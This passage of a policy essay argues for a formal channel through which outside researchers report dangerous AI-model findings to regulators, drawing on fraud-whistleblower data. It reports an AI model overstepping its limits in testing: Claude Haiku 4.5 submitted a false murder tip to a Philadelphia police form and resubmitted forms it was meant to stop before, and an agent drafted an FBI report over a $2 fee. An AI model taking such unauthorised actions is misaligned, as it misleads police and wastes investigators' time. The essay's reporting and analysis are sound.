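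This danger remains even if an authority publishes no route. A worried researcher may still send the prompts to a general address, a panel member's university account and politicians. Clear instructions to leave the prompts out of the first message would make that less likely.

Competitors, campaigners and investors might also file reports to damage a developer, but their motives alone are a poor reason to reject the reports. Short sellers profit from bad news about a company, yet they revealed about one in seven of the frauds in the table. Officials learn something useful if a competitor's experiment works, and if it doesn't, they can close the file privately and deny the competitor publicity. The SEC can permanently bar people from its programme for making three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025. An AI regulator could similarly stop reading submissions from people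 who repeatedly sent it false evidence.

#### The false tip in Philadelphia

Automated submissions are harder to deal with because possibly no one intended to send them. On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police web form for tips about unsolved murders. The tip reported someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

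The tip went to spam, for reasons officials did not explain, and never reached the department's investigators. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. They then found the tip in the website's records and called the delay "unacceptable".

The spam filter that caught this tip may also be hiding real ones. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the model left the optional name and contact fields blank, as a frightened witness might. If the tip was marked as spam because those fields were blank, real tips could be marked the same way. Nobody at the police noticed this one for more than 11 weeks, and they might never find out about the others.

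An AI regulator could receive false reports from the companies it supervises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and some of the affected websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before submitting a form but sent it several times because it expected another confirmation page. A final page clearly warning that the next click would file a real report might prevent some accidents like this, but it would not stop a person from deliberately using AI to write a thousand false reports.

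Checking senders' identities would stop more of them. The authority could require a named person who has reviewed the evidence and takes responsibility for it, and confirm the name through a university or a national electronic identity scheme. It should not reject evidence just because AI helped produce it, since researchers often use software to run and score hundreds of trials. An AI agent may also report something real that is too trivial to pursue. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* describes a test in which an agent running a vending machine business drafted a report to the FBI about a $2 fee, but Anthropic's staff stopped the message.

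Identity checks would be a mistake on a reporting route for insiders. In the ACFE survey, 14% of tips were anonymous. Dyck and colleagues found that in 45% of the cases employees revealed, the employee did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The AI Office already distinguishes between insiders and complainants on identity checks, and it could treat outside researchers like complainants.

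### Five things that go missing

Without a published route, there may be no dated record that a warning reached the authority. The inspector general could criticise the SEC in such detail because investigators could establish what Markopolos had sent and when. If a researcher mentions a danger to an official at a conference and the official forgets, nobody can later show that the regulator was told. Researchers can keep copies of their own letters, but a reference number from the authority is much harder to dispute.

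Researchers also lose any specific promise of a reply. California has published a route without promising a reply, but writing a procedure at least forces an authority to decide what senders can expect. Even a short reply can be useful. "We could not reproduce this" tells the researcher to check the experiment, and "we already have this" saves them another month of work. If they hear nothing, they can't tell whether to wait, publish or try another country.

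Equal access for researchers without contacts is harder to replace. Relying on personal contacts is unfair to those researchers, but the regulator has more to lose, because its contacts will tend to study the same models, in the same languages, with the same methods. A doctoral student in Nairobi who tests a model in Swahili may find a failure that none of those contacts has looked for.

Separate reports may also never be read side by side. Suppose three laboratories each find that a model helps with a different stage of making a pathogen. Each result looks minor, and each laboratory responsibly leaves the details out of its paper. Only someone who sees all three sets of details can tell that the model covers the whole process. A regulator with one secure register could notice this. Teams within the regulator would have to share the register, because two SEC teams once examined Madoff at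 the same time without initially knowing about each other.

Finally, there are no public statistics. The SEC's public report shows how many tips arrived, what they were about and how many came from the same two people. Legislators can use these figures to decide whether an office needs more staff or better filters. If researchers' evidence about AI models is scattered across inboxes, nobody can count it, and officials who say they receive very little may be right but not know why. The Future of Life Institute asked the EU to publish the scientific panel's alerts with the names removed, arguing that others could then check the panel's assessments and build on them. Statistics alone would not allow that, but they would show which kinds of danger people were reporting.

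### The argument that existing channels are enough

The best argument against a new route is that important evidence already gets through. The break-in at Hugging Face and the agents on the German wiki both came to light without a public form. AI safety is a small field, and the scientific panel's members know many of the people in it. A researcher with a striking result can publish it the same day, and journalists are eager for such stories. If officials become interested, they can demand the developer's documents or evaluate the model themselves, and they will learn more that way than from an outsider's file. A form might then mainly attract evidence too weak to convince a colleague, a journal or a reporter.

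The fraud research gives this view some support. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, journalists' share of the discoveries rose from 13% to 24%, and having inside information no longer made a clear difference. The worst frauds may therefore be exposed even if the people closest to them stay silent, and a model that helps with biological weapons would be at least as newsworthy as a large fraud.

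But the study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show that the worst ones always do. Press coverage doesn't guarantee action either. According to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*, in 2001 two articles in financial journals questioned Madoff's returns, but his scheme continued for another seven years.

Publication also works least well for the most dangerous findings, because the pathogen researcher would have to leave out the prompts. The AI Office's powers don't solve this problem, because officials need a reason to examine a particular model for a particular danger before they use those powers. A paper that omits the prompts may not give them enough reason, though a phone call to the researcher might.

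The sceptics have a stronger point when they ask for an example. Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an AI regulator missed a serious danger because a researcher had nowhere to send the evidence. Such a case would be hard to find, since a regulator has no record of evidence it never received. Even so, a small office can reasonably want more than a hypothetical case before it takes staff off other work.

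A trial could settle much of this disagreement. For one year, the AI Office could accept repeatable evidence about models' capabilities from named outside researchers. It could then publish how many submissions it received, how many it reproduced and how many contained something it didn't already know. If almost none did, the Office could stop accepting submissions, having used some months of staff time.
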